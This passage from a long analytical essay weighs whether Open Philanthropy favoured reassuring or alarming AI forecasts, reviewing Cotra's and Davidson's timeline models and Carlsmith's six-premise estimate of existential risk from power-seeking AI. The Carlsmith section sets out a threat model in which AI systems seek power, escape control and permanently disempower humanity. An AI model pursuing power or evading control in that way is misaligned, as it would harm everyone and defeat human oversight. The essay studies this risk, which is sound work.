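The credibility argument can also be tested once a critic commits to its two claims, that dissent does not move the money and that it wins trust. The Future Fund, FTX's grantmaking arm, showed how to test the first claim when it announced its own AI prize in 2022. It said that learning it was wrong "would change how we allocate hundreds of millions of dollars". FTX collapsed within two months, so nobody found out whether the fund would have followed through. Coefficient Giving could state in advance a level of risk, how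 it would estimate the risk, and how much it would cut its AI budget if the estimate fell below that level. If the estimate did fall below it and the cut followed, dissent would have changed where the money went.

To test the claim about trust, researchers could give one random group of journalists or congressional staff a description of the funder's AI grants, and another group the same description plus an account of the prizes for dissent. If both groups then trusted the funder's research equally, the prizes would not have made it more credible to them.

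## The opposite charge, that the funder favoured low risk and long timelines

Yudkowsky believes that Open Philanthropy preferred to hear that AI was safe and far off, whereas both the alarm charge and the usual defences against it assume that the funder preferred to hear that AI was dangerous and near. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, posted in December 2025, he argues that two beliefs controlled the funder's grants and publicity before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The first was that powerful AI had at least an even chance of taking 30 years or more to arrive, and the second was that the chance of AI ruining everything was 10 per cent or less. He thinks that both were badly wrong and that researchers who wanted the money learned to give the funder those conclusions. If he is right, the funder wanted the low-risk findings that defenders call unwelcome.

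### The accusation and the evidence for it

Yudkowsky relies mainly on two reports by Open Philanthropy staff. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on timelines gave a median about 30 years ahead, and Joe Carlsmith's put the risk from power-seeking AI at about 5 per cent. He invited insiders to prove him wrong, but they would have to show that someone with shorter timelines or a higher estimate of ruin had controlled substantial funding before ChatGPT, or that the organisation had put its reputation behind such views. He would not count debate among the staff, since an organisation can tolerate dissent and still spend its money according to the prevailing opinion.

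He also rejected hedges, such as a public concession that powerful AI had a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2036. He compared it to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking steamship announcing, while others try to fill the lifeboats, that the ship has a 10 per cent chance of sinking within the week. The announcement would warn passengers who thought the ship unsinkable, but those who already knew about the iceberg would see it as giving everyone else a reason to stay in their cabins.

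Yudkowsky suspects that the funder picked grantees who agreed with it and that researchers knew "implicitly where their bread is buttered". He doesn't estimate how much each effect mattered. He names no grantee who lowered an estimate for money, and Politico's report likewise named none who had raised one.

The closest example in the thread is a grant to Yudkowsky's own institute. One commenter recalled that Open Philanthropy, in its write-up of the grant, said any sum between $0.5 million and $1.5 million would have been defensible, and that it chose the lowest because of the signal a larger grant would send. The same commenter had heard a rumour that academics interviewed by the funder's staff dismissed the institute as cranks. If both stories are true, the funder gave less money to a group with much higher estimates of ruin, but it may have done so because of the academics' low opinion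 of the group rather than its estimates.

### What Open Philanthropy believed

Of those who replied, only Rohin Shah plainly accepted both of Yudkowsky's numbers. Shah, now a research scientist at Google DeepMind, was the Berkeley researcher to whom one of the funder's staff had declined to give an opinion. He wrote that if one had to ascribe beliefs to the organisation around 2020, a median of about 30 years and a risk of about 10 per cent would be reasonable, though they left out a great deal. His own estimate of the risk was similar. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), he guessed, very roughly, that there was a 90 per cent chance that AI would not cause human extinction even if people worried about the long-term future did nothing more about it. Such a match between a funder and someone at a group it funds could come from selection, from pressure or from the two parties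 finding the same arguments convincing.

Cotton-Barratt thought that Yudkowsky was right about the direction of the difference between his own beliefs and the funder's but overstated its size. A commenter who goes by Buck disputed that the organisation had a single view. According to Buck, many staff put the risk above 10 per cent and expected powerful AI in less than 30 years. Buck had found Carlsmith's paper "silly" at the time, and believed that most people working on AI grants had higher estimates than Carlsmith. Yudkowsky's numbers may therefore match the organisation's best-known reports better than the views of the people deciding on grants.

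Karnofsky, who oversaw the AI work from 2016 to 2022, replied with his own estimates. In November 2021 he put the probability of transformative AI at 10 per cent or more by 2036, 50 per cent by 2060 and about 67 per cent by 2100. By December 2025 he thought it more than 50 per cent likely by 2036, and "indeed by 2031 or so". He accepted that his earlier estimates might count as bad timelines, depending on how foreseeable the change was. His 2021 median was about ten years later than Cotra's, which supports Yudkowsky's memory that leaders who disagreed with her mostly expected AI later than she did.

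Karnofsky's record on risk fits the accusation less well. In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT was released, he was in charge of the funder's AI work and wrote publicly that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover under 10 per cent or over 90 per cent. Commenters at first dated this to December, but one of them noticed that the December post was quoting the earlier one. Yudkowsky was unimpressed, partly because a "takeover" might include good outcomes, though another commenter was fairly sure that Karnofsky meant a catastrophe. The statement counts against the low-risk half of the accusation, but the range is so wide that it gives little idea of what the funder would have liked a grantee to find. Karnofsky later said that he would now put the top of the range at around 50 per cent.

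People close to the organisation may also have held shorter timelines than they stated publicly. One commenter remembered a private talk in 2018, given by about two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy or advised it. The speakers took short timelines seriously but demanded confidentiality, because they feared others would conclude that AI was worth getting into rather than that it was dangerous. The account is anonymous and nobody can check it, but if it is accurate, the estimates published in these years were more reassuring than what the funder's circle privately believed.

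The philosopher William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, had a similar impression. In his reply to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he wrote that close advisers to the funder's staff had timelines of 10 to 20 years in 2017, and that people around the organisation generally had shorter timelines than those in Cotra's report. Yudkowsky had also accused Oxford's effective altruists, and on that charge the philosopher Toby Ord had data. In 2017 he had asked colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, to draw their probability curves for human-level AI without seeing each other's. The eight medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. Six of the eight were well under 30 years away. The exercise is good evidence of what those eight people believed, but they did not run Open Philanthropy, and drawing curves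 privately did not promote short timelines in public.

### Whether the grants followed the numbers

Even if the funder thought powerful AI was 30 years off, it might have spent its money as though AI were closer. Shah and Buck both say that it did. Their reason is that people in the field thought they could more easily influence a future in which AI arrived early or the risk was high, so money aimed at such a future would achieve more.

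Suppose a grantmaker thinks powerful AI has a 20 per cent chance of arriving early. The grantmaker also thinks a grant aimed at early arrival would do five times as much good if AI comes early as a grant aimed at late arrival would do if AI comes late. The first grant has an expected value of 0.2 × 5 = 1.0, and the second has 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The grantmaker should therefore choose the first, even while believing that AI will probably arrive late.

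Buck had the impression that most of the AI safety money went to work on scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risk than Yudkowsky's two numbers. He cited a 2016 post in which Karnofsky wrote that a probability above 10 per cent of powerful AI within 20 years was important to how highly he ranked the cause. Buck argued that a funder that assumed timelines of more than 30 years and a risk below 10 per cent would have made very different grants. He acknowledged that he had backed up only some of these claims. Nobody in the thread sorted the grants by the scenario they were meant for, which would have settled the question.

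Yudkowsky answered that grants offered in that spirit do harm. If a funder tells researchers that AI is probably far off and won't kill everyone, but that the funder will pay for some papers just in case, he expects the papers to make things worse. He also doubted that the field would have been worse off without Open Philanthropy. Buck then asked whether Yudkowsky's evidence had been relevant to the question at all. He had some reason to ask, because Yudkowsky had first asked who controlled the money and then, when Buck answered that people had directed it at short timelines, replied that the money was harmful anyway. That is a different complaint, which no record of grants could refute.

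Karnofsky made a broader version of the same defence. He wrote that a trader can work hard on whether to buy a stock and which risks to hedge without fully forecasting its price. He said he had spent much of his time at Open Philanthropy asking what it should do if only ten, five or three years remained. He also thought that following the people with the shortest timelines would often have led to worse decisions, because many of them wanted more money for alignment research and less effort on policy, and some treated the amount paid out as a measure of success.

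Yudkowsky's test also required publicity, and the best counterexample on that point is a report by Tom Davidson, another member of the staff, which reached much shorter timelines than Cotra's. Open Philanthropy published it two months after ChatGPT came out, which raises the suspicion that it held the report back until short timelines became respectable. Someone who had worked on the engineering replied that the basic model existed by December 2021 and that the report was nearly final before ChatGPT's release. Shah added that a large, dysfunctional organisation could not have noticed the change of mood, revised its strategy, told its staff and polished a suppressed report in two months. Open Philanthropy did, then, pay an employee for at least a year to develop an argument for shorter timelines, but this doesn't quite pass Yudkowsky's test, because the public saw none of the work until after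 ChatGPT.

### Whether the superforecasters could sense what was welcome

Yudkowsky cited the superforecasters of the 2022 tournament as his example of outsiders giving the funder what it wanted. He wrote that they had given AI a 1 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI did win gold by then. One commenter checked the tournament report and found that the figure was at least 5 per cent. The same commenter had suggested using the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's figure of 8 per cent as a guess at Open Philanthropy's own view. If that guess is right, the superforecasters were only a little less bullish than the funder on this question.

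The superforecasters were much further from Cotra's report on computing power, forecasting only a small fraction of the spending it had projected. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* puts their answers into Cotra's model. With the most conservative of those answers, the model gives transformative AI by 2100 a probability below 50%. Most of the gap comes from how fast they expected the price of computing to fall and spending on the largest training runs to grow.

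Since the superforecasters had not echoed the funder's views, Yudkowsky suggested a subtler kind of conformity. He argued that an institution that wants to seem daring may invite disagreement but welcome it from only one side. He calls the welcome kind "we need two Stalins" criticism, in which a regime's critic complains only that it hasn't gone far enough. As evidence, he cited Open Philanthropy's 2023 essay contest, which he said had predictably given all its money to arguments for longer timelines and lower risk. If he could predict that, he argued, so could people who produce superforecasts for a living.

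The tournament ended in October 2022, but the funder did not announce the contest's winners until September 2023, so the superforecasters would have had to guess the funder's taste without the best evidence of it. The commenter also pointed out that the reverse story is just as easy to tell, since a dysfunctional funder might want forecasters to be more alarmed than its own staff so that the staff looked moderate. An explanation that requires forecasters to detect a secret preference should start with a low probability, and a tournament and a contest provide little evidence to raise it.

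The simpler explanation, that nearly everybody underestimated AI, has some support from outside the tournament. The commenter noted that advisers to Open Philanthropy had made outsized returns by betting on faster progress than financial markets expected, and investors had no reason to please a grant officer. Yudkowsky said that he should move somewhat towards thinking that the superforecasters had honestly produced a terrible forecast, though it still surprised him that they hadn't said they didn't know.

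### Contrary to what?

Yudkowsky and the funder's defenders disagree about the direction of the bias partly because they judge findings against different baselines. A 5 per cent risk of catastrophe, which Yudkowsky considers absurdly low, is half of what Shah took to be the funder's view and below the lowest figure that Karnofsky found reasonable in 2022. To tell whether a finding was unwelcome to the funder, one has to compare it with what the funder itself believed.

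That belief also has to be the one the funder held at the time. In his reply to Yudkowsky, Matthew Barnett gave a median of around 2045 for transformative AI, using Cotra's demanding definition of software that would speed up world economic growth tenfold. A grantee who reached that result in November 2021 would have put transformative AI 15 years earlier than Karnofsky did. By December 2025, the same result would have been about 14 years later than his own estimate. A defender could list it as a long-timeline finding that the funder had tolerated, but in 2021 it would have been a short-timeline one.

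Yudkowsky's own position is harder to use as a baseline. One commenter inferred a median of 2028 to 2030 from a bet Yudkowsky made in 2017 and a tweet he posted in December 2022, neither entirely serious. Yudkowsky replied that he had mainly told Cotra that nobody knew, and had called her timelines too long only because she was entitled to ask which way he thought she was wrong. Karnofsky defended his 2021 estimates by saying he knew of very few people who had contradicted them with anything as specific and closer to the truth, though he credited the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo.

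If the funder rewarded alarm, the research it funded should give estimates of risk above the funder's own. If it rewarded agreement, the estimates should be close to its own, and only a preference for reassurance should push them below. The superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.38 per cent, about a twenty-sixth of the 10 per cent that Shah ascribed to the organisation, though his figure was for ruin, which is a broader category than extinction. This is strong evidence against pressure to be alarmed, and fairly strong evidence against pressure to agree. Yudkowsky can still count it, along with the prize-winning essays, as a sign that the funder welcomed reassurance.

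The arithmetic for a randomly chosen study is the same as for the alarm charge. If the suspected bias towards reassurance is equally strong, each low-risk result multiplies the odds of that bias by 1.8, so the same study can count against the alarm charge and in favour of the opposite one. Distinguishing bias from an honest mistake would require knowing whether forecasters without the funder's money gave higher estimates. The thread has comparisons only for the speed of progress, and they conflict. Financial markets also underestimated that speed, but Yudkowsky thought that prediction markets had done much better than the superforecasters. This didn't surprise one commenter, because the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold attract many people who worry about AI risk or work in AI.

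Carlsmith's estimate of 5 per cent and Cotra's estimate of 2050 are much weaker evidence of dissent than the superforecasters' answer. According to accounts in the thread, people in and around the organisation expected powerful AI in about 10 to about 40 years, and Yudkowsky remembers being told that the two reports represented its view. A critic who thinks the funding inflates estimates of risk can accept that both reports reflected the organisation's sincere beliefs, and so doesn't have to explain why it tolerated them.

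## What Open Philanthropy's own staff estimated about AI timelines

Between 2020 and 2023, Open Philanthropy's staff published three long reports on when AI might transform the world, with estimates decades apart. Ajeya Cotra's report gave a median near 2050. Tom Davidson published one in 2021 that gave only a 20 per cent chance by 2100, and another in 2023 that moved Cotra's date ten years earlier. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, posted in September 2020, Cotra asked readers not to share her graphs widely, partly because the conclusions did not reflect Open Philanthropy's institutional view "yet". In an annotated list of staff writings from October 2024, Open Philanthropy wrote of an institutional view on AI that "no such view exists".

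The earliest dated estimate on the list is Karnofsky's figure from 2016, a more than 10 per cent chance by 2036. This was no bolder than the combined forecast of machine-learning researchers in a survey Katja Grace led the same year, which gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would outperform humans at every task within nine years and a 50 per cent chance within 45 years, or by 2061. The American public was bolder still in a 2018 poll by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, in which the median respondent gave a 54 per cent chance that machines would beat the typical person at almost all paid work by 2028. However, people can give a pollster such an answer without ever having planned for it. In the discussion under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, Shah recalls, judging mainly by how people acted, that nearly everyone in 2016 to 2020 thought such AI was far off.

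### The biological anchors report (2020)

Cotra asked how much computing power it would take to train a transformative model, and when someone would be able to afford it. The unit of computing power here is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP.

Cotra first estimated how many FLOPs the training would need with the algorithms of 2020. Nobody knew, so she took several guesses from biology, which the report calls "anchors". A low one is the computation a human brain performs while growing up. A very high one is all the computation performed by animal nervous systems over the course of evolution, most of it by nematode worms. The anchors in between start from a model that does about as much computation per second as a brain, a quantity Joe Carlsmith had estimated for Open Philanthropy by four methods. Training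 such a model takes far more computation if it must act for years before getting feedback on its performance than if it must act for seconds. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, Cotra spread 90 per cent of her probability over these anchors and kept 10 per cent for the possibility that all of them were much too low. The middle of the resulting range was about a trillion times the computation used to train GPT-3.

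Three trends then close the gap:

- Better algorithms reduce the computation a given result requires. Cotra assumed that the requirement would halve about every two and a half years.
- Hardware gets cheaper, so each dollar buys more FLOPs.
- Developers spend more. She projected a $1 billion training run by 2025 and slower growth after that, up to a ceiling set by the size of the economy.

The model estimates how many FLOPs the richest developer could buy in a given year. The share of Cotra's range that falls below this amount is the probability that transformative AI is affordable by then. According to *Biological Anchors*, a review by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, this probability was 10 per cent by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100. Cotra's personal estimates were close to the model's. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, from August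 2022, Cotra gave those earlier estimates as roughly 15 per cent by 2036, with a median of about 2050.

Her median was about ten years earlier than that of the researchers Grace had surveyed, but late by the standards of people who worked on AI risk. Most of the Oxford colleagues whom Toby Ord polled in 2017 had medians of 2035 or earlier, and some people at the leading AI companies expected such systems in the late 2020s. One commenter called the draft the best thing anyone had written on AI timelines, but argued that its estimate of the computing power required was much too high.

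### The semi-informative priors report (2021)

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, set aside almost everything Cotra had used. He imagined someone isolated since 1956, when AI research began as a field, who knew only how much effort had gone into it and that it had not yet produced artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. He then asked what probability this person should give to AGI by 2036.

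The simplest version of the model treats each year as one attempt with a fixed but unknown chance of success. Let p be the chance the hermit would have given to the first year. After n years of failure, the chance for the next year is

$$\frac{1}{1/p + n}$$

Davidson's central value for p was 1/300, and by the end of 2020 researchers had failed for 64 years. The chance of success in the 65th year is then 1/(300 + 64) = 1/364, so the chance of failure is 363/364. If they fail that year too, the chance of failure in the next is 364/365, and so on up to 378/379 in the sixteenth year. Multiplied together, these sixteen fractions cancel to 363/379, or 95.8 per cent, which leaves a chance of about 4 per cent that AGI arrives by 2036.

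The choice of p matters much more than the record of failure does:

| Chance given to the first year (p) | Chance of AGI in the first ten years | Chance for the next year after 64 failures | Chance by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 91% | 1/66 | 20% |
| 1/100 | 9% | 1/164 | 9% |
| 1/300 | 3% | 1/364 | 4% |
| 1/1,000 | 1% | 1/1,064 | 1.5% |

The top row is Laplace's rule of succession, an 18th-century formula for estimating a chance from a run of past successes or failures. Davidson rejected it for AGI because in 1956 it would have given a 91 per cent chance of success within ten years, which he considered too high. He preferred values between 1/1,000 and 1/100, based on comparisons with other ambitious research. One comparison used eleven research achievements with a median completion time of 75 years. He called all these comparisons fairly weak.

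His final figure was higher than 4 per cent because he also counted attempts in other ways. He tried defining an attempt as a fixed percentage increase in all the research done so far, or in the computing power used for the largest systems. Both were growing fast, so these definitions put many more attempts in the years to 2036. With his central assumptions, they gave 8 and 15 per cent. He combined them with the calendar version, gave some weight to a later start to serious research, and put an initial 10 per cent on AGI being impossible. The result was about 8 per cent by 2036 and 20 per cent by 2100, and he thought anything from 1 to 18 per cent plausible for 2036.

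Those are long timelines. Cotra's model gave nearly four times as high a probability by 2100. But Davidson offered his number as a starting point, to be revised using evidence he had deliberately left out about how capable AI already was and how fast it was improving. The report was also useful to people who expected AI sooner. It concluded that 64 years of failure is weak evidence against AGI in the next 16, since it lowers the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364. To put the probability of AGI by 2036 much below 5 per cent, someone would have to think that researchers in 1956 should have expected the work to take centuries. Karnofsky discussed the report in an essay on who bears the burden of proof in such forecasts. The 8 per cent also served as an argument for taking 2036 seriously, which a defender of Open Philanthropy should mention when citing it as a finding against the funder's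 interest.

### AI that speeds up AI research (2022 and 2023)

Cotra revised her forecast in August 2022, four months before ChatGPT came out. She now put the probability of transformative AI at about 15 per cent by 2030, 35 per cent by 2036 and 60 per cent by 2050, with a median of about 2040.

Her main reason was a change in what she thought AI would have to do. In 2020 she had pictured a system that could take over nearly all the work people do remotely, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most of the research and engineering behind AI itself. A field that needed ten more years to build an AI scientist would need only one if it first had AI developers that made it ten times as fast. She also thought that such developers would not have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which made the anchors that required less compute more plausible.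 Some evidence pointed the other way, such as companies selling fewer products based on language models than she had expected by then.

Part of the ten-year change therefore came from a lower bar rather than faster progress. The new numbers were also rough, as she said. A commenter under *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* calculated that they implied a 23 per cent chance of arrival between 2036 and 2040 if there had been none before then, and found that surprisingly high.

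Davidson built the same feedback into a model. His takeoff report, which Open Philanthropy published in January 2023, estimates how long it will take to get from AI that can readily do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them. He thought there was about a 50 per cent chance that this would take less than three years. In a simplified case, if AI does 20 per cent of a research laboratory's work without taking up any staff time, the staff can spend all their hours on the other 80 per cent and finish projects 1.25 times as fast. At 50 per cent they are twice as fast, and at 90 per cent ten times as fast. Faster research brings the next increase in automation sooner, which speeds up research again. Cotra's 2020 model had no such loop, because it assumed that algorithms would improve at the same rate however good AI became. Adding the loop moved the median from 2053 to 2043,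 according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026).

This timeline was fairly short when it appeared, but it soon stopped being short compared with other forecasts. In the AI Impacts survey later that year, the combined forecast for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the previous year's survey.

### Why the 2020 date now looks late

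Shah thinks Cotra's timelines were too long mainly because she left out AI's help with AI research. The timing is hard to reconcile with this explanation, because progress had already been far ahead of the 2020 model for years when Alexander judged, in February 2026, that AI had barely begun to improve itself.

His own explanation relies on an analysis by John Crox, who in 2025 compared the assumptions of Cotra and Davidson with Epoch AI's measurements. Cotra and Davidson had come close on spending and hardware prices, but had not allowed for developers running each training job for longer. Their biggest mistake was expecting algorithms to become about 30 per cent more efficient each year. The measured figure was about 200 per cent, which over five years produces a 243-fold gain instead of a fourfold one. Overall, they had expected the effective computing power behind the best models to grow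 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. At a constant 3.6-fold a year, closing a gap of twelve orders of magnitude takes almost 22 years; at 10.7-fold, it takes under 12. When Crox put the measured values into Davidson's model, the date came out as 2030.

Cotra had warned in the report that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends". Her main source was a study of image-recognition programs in which the computation needed for a fixed result had halved every 16 months. She lengthened this to about two and a half years because she expected slower progress on a broad task than on a narrow benchmark that many researchers were trying to beat.

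Cotra replaced the published figure of 16 months with one that made AI look further away, and said that many readers would want to change her own figure. Her choice is some of the best evidence in these reports against the charge of alarmism, because an employee under pressure to make AI look near could have kept the published figure without anyone objecting. Her reasons were sensible at the time, so the choice is only weak evidence for the opposite charge.

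*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) disputes that algorithms were the main problem. It argues that the hard part was estimating how much computing power AGI needs, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. Yudkowsky had also distrusted the anchors from the start. Alexander replies that the estimates barely change if one drops every anchor except a brain-sized model that works over hours to days. That shows the other anchors mattered little, but the one he keeps could still be wrong. If the requirement were a thousand times too high, the forecast would be about three years late at 10.7-fold growth a year, and a little over five years late at the 3.6-fold growth that Cotra and Davidson expected. It would take a much larger error to explain a date that was twenty years late.

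### Which of these forecasts were long

Cotra led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking for technical AI safety in 2024, according to 80,000 Hours, and now works at METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do. Her forecasts have kept getting shorter. In January 2026, she wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that there was a 10 per cent chance AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of the year, meaning that the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its speed. *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan is ‘use AI to make AI safe’* summarises a February interview in which she said she expected AI to beat the best human experts at any remote computer task in the early 2030s.

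Within weeks, one of her January predictions looked too cautious. She had guessed that by December the best system would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. METR's estimate for a model released in February was already about 12 hours, though with a range of 5 to 66. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published in Planned Obsolescence, she raised her guess for the end of the year to more than 100 hours. She still thought full automation of AI research was much more likely within three to five years than in 2026, but wrote that she no longer saw a solid trend that ruled out 2026.

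By November, METR had measured something like the feedback in Davidson's model at Anthropic. It estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. In response, Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation would give superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. This conditional calculation shouldn't be read as her median. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that an AI will outperform the best human AI researchers in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Ord, by contrast, told Wiblin, an interviewer for 80,000 Hours, that his median for transformative AI was 2038, though he couldn't rule out its arrival within nine months.

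| Forecast | Made in | Milestone | Median or expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers in Grace's survey | 2016 | Machines better at every task | 2061 |
| Cotra's report | 2020 | Transformative AI | about 2050 |
| Davidson's priors report | March 2021 | AGI | after 2100 |
| Karnofsky | 2021 | Transformative AI | 2060 |
| Cotra's update | August 2022 | Transformative AI, with a lower bar | about 2040 |
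| Davidson's takeoff model | January 2023 | AGI | 2043 |
| Cotra | February 2026 | AI better than top experts at remote work | early 2030s |
| Ord | 2026 | Transformative AI | 2038 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

The forecasts use different milestones, and the differences matter more as the predicted dates get closer. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, points out that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median timeline. In 2020, when the predicted dates were thirty years away, a gap of a few years between "transformative AI" and "AGI" made little difference to whether a forecast counted as long.

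Cotra's estimate of 2050 was earlier than that of the expert survey at the time, and came to look late only because AI progressed faster than she had assumed. Karnofsky's estimate of 2060 almost exactly matched the experts'. Davidson's estimate of 2043 was a little earlier than the experts' in 2023 and is later than most forecasts now. Only Davidson's report on priors gave a much longer timeline than experts did when it appeared, and he had left out evidence that might have brought it closer to theirs.

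## Carlsmith's estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI

Open Philanthropy's staff tried to work out how dangerous powerful AI would be, as well as when it would arrive. Their best-known estimate of the risk is Joe Carlsmith's, at about 5 per cent. Carlsmith was an employee, not a grantee. He joined full-time at the beginning of 2019 and came to lead the Worldview Investigations team, which also produced Cotra's and Davidson's reports. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, from November 2025, he recalls an early summary of the hypotheses they were investigating: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". A critic could fairly object that all four lean towards alarm. But the team also wanted thoughtful readers to be able to follow its reasoning and point out mistakes, even if they didn't trust the staff.

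Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, addressed the "AI bad" part. An AI system that plans ahead has a reason to gain money, computing power and influence, because these help with almost any goal. Carlsmith asked how likely it was that by 2070 people would build such systems, lose control of them and permanently lose power to them. He left out other dangers, such as people misusing AI that works as intended. When he announced the draft in *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, he wrote that the views were his own and not the institution's.

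### The six premises

Carlsmith split the argument into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

1. By 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build AI that beats the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. The AI also makes and carries out plans, and it understands what it could gain from power over people (65 per cent).
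2. People have strong incentives to build such systems (80 per cent).
3. It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to use (40 per cent).
4. Some of the systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, and together they cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65 per cent).
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40 per cent).
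6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe (95 per cent).

Multiplied together, these give

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.051$$

or about 5 per cent.

His 40 per cent for the third premise reflects his expectation that it would be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances. The figure is not higher because a system only has to behave well in the situations it meets, and its developers can test it, monitor it and limit what it can do. On the fifth premise, he pointed out that a trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and far short of the end of human control, though he still thought things would look dire by then.

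Carlsmith did not claim much precision. Using low guesses for every premise, he got an overall risk of about 1 per cent, and using high guesses he got about 40 per cent. His central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent, depending partly on his mood. He also admitted that the people he talked to most about these issues were "*heavily* selected for being concerned about them", and that he was too, having chosen to work on existential risk at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith, whom the funder had selected, thus shared the worry about selection by the funder. He tried to allow for this in his numbers but could do so only hazily.

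In May 2022 he added a note in which he raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. He gave no new figures for the separate premises, but a change in timelines alone could account for most of the increase. His 65 per cent for the first premise drew on Open Philanthropy's own research into timelines, which now looks too cautious. Treating the first two premises as certain and keeping his 2021 figures for the other four gives a total of 9.9 per cent, which is nearly double his original estimate and requires no change of opinion about how hard AI is to control.

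Carlsmith left for Anthropic in November 2025 to help write the document that sets out how its AI model Claude should behave. He wrote that he was "substantially more worried" than a typical person there about existential risk from misalignment, in which an AI has goals its makers did not intend.

### Whether six steps make the danger look too small

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky calls the report a "blatant Multiple Stage Fallacy". He objects that anyone can make an event look unlikely by splitting it into many steps and giving each a moderate probability. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calculates that three steps at 50 per cent each give 12.5 per cent and six give about 1.6 per cent, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5 per cent falls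 between the two, and Soares worried that the multi-step format had produced most of it.

The mistake comes from treating related events as if they were separate. Suppose that five events each have a 50 per cent chance. If they are independent, the chance that all five happen is 3.1 per cent. Now suppose that they all depend on whether society handles new dangers competently. If it doesn't, each event has a 90 per cent chance, and if it does, each has a 10 per cent chance. If competence and incompetence are equally likely, each event on its own still has a 50 per cent chance, but the chance of all five is

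$$0.5 \times 0.9^5 + 0.5 \times 0.1^5 \approx 0.295$$

A careful forecaster would give the first event a probability of 50 per cent. Assuming in each case that the earlier events had happened, the forecaster would give the second 82 per cent, the third 89 per cent, and the fourth and fifth about 90 per cent each. A forecaster who forgot to raise the later probabilities to account for the earlier events would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than nine.

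Carlsmith estimated the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones were true, so the dispute is over whether he raised the later probabilities enough. Soares thought he had not, especially for the fifth premise. Soares believed that an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage would usually be able to kill everyone. Carlsmith was sympathetic to this argument and had been thinking about revising that premise. Raising its probability from 40 to 80 per cent would have doubled his overall estimate.

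Carlsmith did not accept the general charge, because some events do require several unlikely things to happen. His example was a prediction that on New Year's Day lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. Judging this in one step would probably hide how unlikely it is. In an appendix he had also redone his argument with only three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. This is a weak check, since he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises and had tried to keep his numbers consistent.

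Soares's own figures are a slightly better test. He put the risk at 77 per cent with three steps, and at 69 per cent when he quickly filled in Carlsmith's six. The extra steps lowered his estimate, as he had predicted, but only by 8 points, while he and Carlsmith were more than 70 points apart with three steps. Most of their disagreement must therefore have been about AI and society.

Soares also showed how someone could use the same method to make survival look unlikely. If humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture, and the chances of these are 50, 75 and 60 per cent, then its chance of getting all three is only 22.5 per cent. Carlsmith answered that people might survive even if some of these conditions weren't met. The same objection applies to his own argument, since a catastrophe could happen even if some of his premises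 were false. He had acknowledged this in the report and thought it might add a percentage point or two to his estimate.

### The invited reviewers

Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review the draft and published the reviews of those who agreed. It asked them for a probability for each premise in a form titled *Alignment report reviewer questions*. Carlsmith would see their answers by default, but they could send other comments privately to another staff member. *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2021) now lists twelve reviewers, ten by name. An academic economist also wrote a review but declined to make it public.

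The reviewers' totals ranged from 0.00002 per cent (Thorstad) to more than 77 per cent (Soares), and seven of the twelve were below Carlsmith's 5 per cent. The median was just under 3 per cent, but a few very high totals raised the average to about 17 per cent. Either figure is a fair summary of the group, but the reviewers were less worried than Carlsmith by the median and more worried by the average.

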